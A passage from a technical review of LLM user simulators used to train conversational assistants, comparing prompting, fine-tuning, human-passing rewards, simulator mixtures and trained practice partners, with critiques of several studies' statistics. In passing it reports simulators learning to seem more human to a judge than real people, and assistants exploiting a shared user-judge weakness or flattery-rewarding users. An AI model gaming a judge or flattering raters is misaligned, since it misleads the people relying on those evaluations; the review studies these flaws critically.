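|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Overall similarity to people | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt improved the first two measures and made the rest worse. This result comes from one prompt on one model, so it doesn't show that prompting always fails, but a developer who changes the instructions should also measure behavior the new prompt doesn't mention.

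Zerhoudi and colleagues had a similar result when they told their simulator to write short messages. Its search queries shrank from 28 words to 9, as short as a person's, but it still didn't ask for the same things as people. It overestimated search quality by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.136.

### Fine-tuning on users' messages

Fine-tuning removed most of that error. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the human search messages. In each of four further rounds, they sampled several messages for each turn, kept those that a classifier rated most human, and trained the model on them. The resulting simulator overestimated search quality by 0.014, which was not significantly different from zero.

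They also trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from human ones and measured the chance that it would rank a random pair correctly. It was 0.88 for the original simulator and 0.45 after fine-tuning, where 0.5 means guessing. The extra rounds left it between 0.42 and 0.50, so nearly all of the improvement had already come from simple imitation.

Zerhoudi and colleagues had three people try to spot this simulator in 30 trials each. They were right in only 4 to 11 trials, when guessing would give about 15. Someone guessing would get 4 or fewer right about three times in 100,000, so at least one judge could evidently tell the simulated user from the real one but took the simulated user for the human. This seems to conflict with the researchers' claim that even a person reading the full dialogue can't distinguish the two.

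Wang and colleagues, who trained the document and maths assistants described earlier, fine-tuned a simulator to predict the user's turns when given the correct answer, then froze it while the assistant trained with it. Maths accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.3% for an assistant trained with a simulator that was only prompted. Over three runs, the standard deviations were 1.3 and 3.4 points, so the difference is only about one standard error. Fine-tuning the simulator had a much clearer benefit on documents.

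The paper describes the simulator's training data as real human conversations, but the large Qwen model mentioned earlier wrote the user's turns, so neither result is evidence of how well a simulator imitates people.

A fine-tuned simulator can also be realistic in one setting and unrealistic in another. In Mehri and colleagues' study, HumanLM-opinion, an 8-billion-parameter simulator, resembled real coding users as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On Zhou and colleagues' index, it scored 46.9, the lowest of the 16 simulators. UserLM-8b was the closest to real writers, although its training data overlapped with the test. It scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The customer-service tasks require a user to keep to exact names, numbers and instructions, while the WildChat goals leave more freedom. A developer should therefore test a simulator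 on the kind of conversation the preference pairs come from.

### Rewarding messages that pass for human

Imitation treats one recorded message as the right answer, although the same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for writing anything that could pass as the real user's message. A language-model judge sees the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and scores them from 1 (the real reply looks human) to 7 (the simulated one does). If the score is $s$, the reward is

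$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 exists because simulators in early experiments learned to look more human to the judge than real people did. The formula still rewards a simulator for seeming slightly more human than the person, since a score of 4, which means the judge can't tell the two apart, earns 0.50, while a score of 5 earns 0.67.

This may have affected the test with people, in which 360 participants tried to pick the real message. In chat conversations, they chose the simulated message 57% of the time (±5 points). When the simulator had learned only by imitation, they chose it 49% of the time, which is closer to the 50% expected if people couldn't tell the two apart. The new reward was more useful on Reddit discussions, where it raised the figure from 41% to 50%.

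For branched pairs, simulated users need to match how often people respond in each way, as well as pass as human in each message. Suppose 60% of real users answer a clarifying question and 40% refuse. A simulator that always answers could pass as human every time, because an answer is always plausible, but it would make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. The reward doesn't encourage the simulator to refuse as often as people do, so training could reduce the variety of simulated users, much as a low temperature does. Mehri and colleagues' comparison of distributions could reveal that loss.

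### Mixing simulators

Another way to widen the population is to pick one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Mehri and colleagues tested 11 such pairs, and the table shows how far four of them were from real users.

| Task | Simulators | First alone | Second alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| Coding | Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.427 | 0.346 |
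| Writing | Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| Writing | Gemma-4-31B and UserLM-8b | 0.545 | 0.411 | 0.441 |

With fixed clusters, the divergence of an even mixture of two simulators can't be larger than the average of their divergences. A mixture is therefore a reasonable choice if the developer doesn't know which simulator is better. It beats the better simulator only if the two make different mistakes and neither is much worse overall.

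The same limits apply to preference labels. Averaging cancels opposite errors, such as one simulator overrating a clarifying question by 0.2 and another underrating it by 0.2, but it does not remove errors the simulators share, such as too much patience. Shared errors are a serious concern because many of the 24 simulators behaved alike, especially those from the same model family.

### Simulators trained as practice partners

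The simulator in *MIMESIS* learned in three stages. It first learned to imitate users in human conversations. It then learned to write private thoughts before its own messages, using conversations in which people had explained why they wrote each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. Finally, it learned 13 difficult habits through reinforcement learning, including withholding its criteria, gradually changing its goals and not cooperating with clarifying questions.

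These habits address the excessive patience that makes asking questions seem to have no downside. But the reward for them depends on whether a habit appears at a suitable moment, seems natural and fits the facts of the task, not on whether it appears as often as it does among people. That may be enough to give an agent varied practice, but the label of a branched pair can change with the share of users who refuse to answer.

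The evidence that the simulator makes tasks realistically difficult may be flawed. In *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was within 10.3 points of a human baseline of 63.6% with trained simulators, but at least 14.9 points away with every off-the-shelf model. Zhou and colleagues reported the same baseline for GPT-5.2, and *MIMESIS* uses their benchmark. If the human figure comes from their study, *MIMESIS* compares GPT-5.5's success with simulators to GPT-5.2's success with people. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher than 63.6% with people, in which case frontier simulators would inflate success by less than the 20 points mentioned earlier, and the trained simulators' advantage would also be smaller.

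*MIMESIS* also uses the simulator's private thoughts to train the agent. A coach turns the thoughts and the user's next message into short notes on how the agent could have served the user better. A copy of the agent that can see the notes then guides the original word by word. This improved results further with all nine test simulators. It also extracts more information from a single continuation than a final score does.

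The simulators in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* privately rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before each message, and those ratings can serve as the training reward. According to the paper, training on these ratings matched training with a separate judge and needed less than half the computation. However, Gemini wrote the example ratings, so the simulators learned Gemini's estimates of how the users felt.

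Simulators fine-tuned with these private evaluations missed more of the points where real users complained than simulators fine-tuned on messages alone. Missing those complaints would favour flawed replies. When one model is both the user and the judge, an assistant can also gain twice from the same weakness, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with users who rewarded flattery.

### Which corrections reached people

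Researchers compared most of these simulators with human behaviour in some way, but far fewer tested the assistants that had trained with them.

| Correction | Test of the simulator | Test of assistants trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic prompt | people playing customers | none |
| Fine-tuning on search messages | competition organizers' messages and three human judges | none |
| Copying a larger simulator | none against people | the larger simulator as the user |
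| Reward for passing as human | 360 human judges | none |
| Mixing simulators | WildChat users | none |
| Thirteen difficult habits | people's conversations and success rates | nine other simulators |
| Private ratings | WildChat users | an automatic benchmark |
| Fine-tuning on WildChat | WildChat users | 283 people |

Only the last has evidence that people prefer the resulting assistant, and in that experiment a 3-billion-parameter assistant helped with writing.

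### Why a less cooperative user may not help

Even an accurate correction may not produce a better assistant. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared training with simulated users who withheld part of their replies to training with ideal users. Training with the withholding users didn't make the assistant any better at serving users who withhold information.

One likely explanation is that withheld answers weaken the training signal without changing which question is best. Suppose two questions lead to scores of 0.9 and 0.7 if the user answers, and either leads to 0.4 if the user doesn't. If half of the users withhold the answer, the average scores fall to 0.65 and 0.55, and the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. The first question is still better, but if scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, labeling it correctly 95% of the time takes 136 continuations per branch instead of 34. Some conversations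 will also fail whatever the assistant does, so it learns little from them.

Withholding can change whether a question is worth asking. If an immediate draft is worth 0.6, both questions beat it with ideal users, but only the first does when half of the users withhold the answer. Training with users who sometimes withhold answers should therefore help most where a question is barely worth asking, and an average over many tasks could hide that benefit. A developer could find the best question with cooperative simulated users, then compare it with an immediate draft using simulated users who answer as often as real people do.
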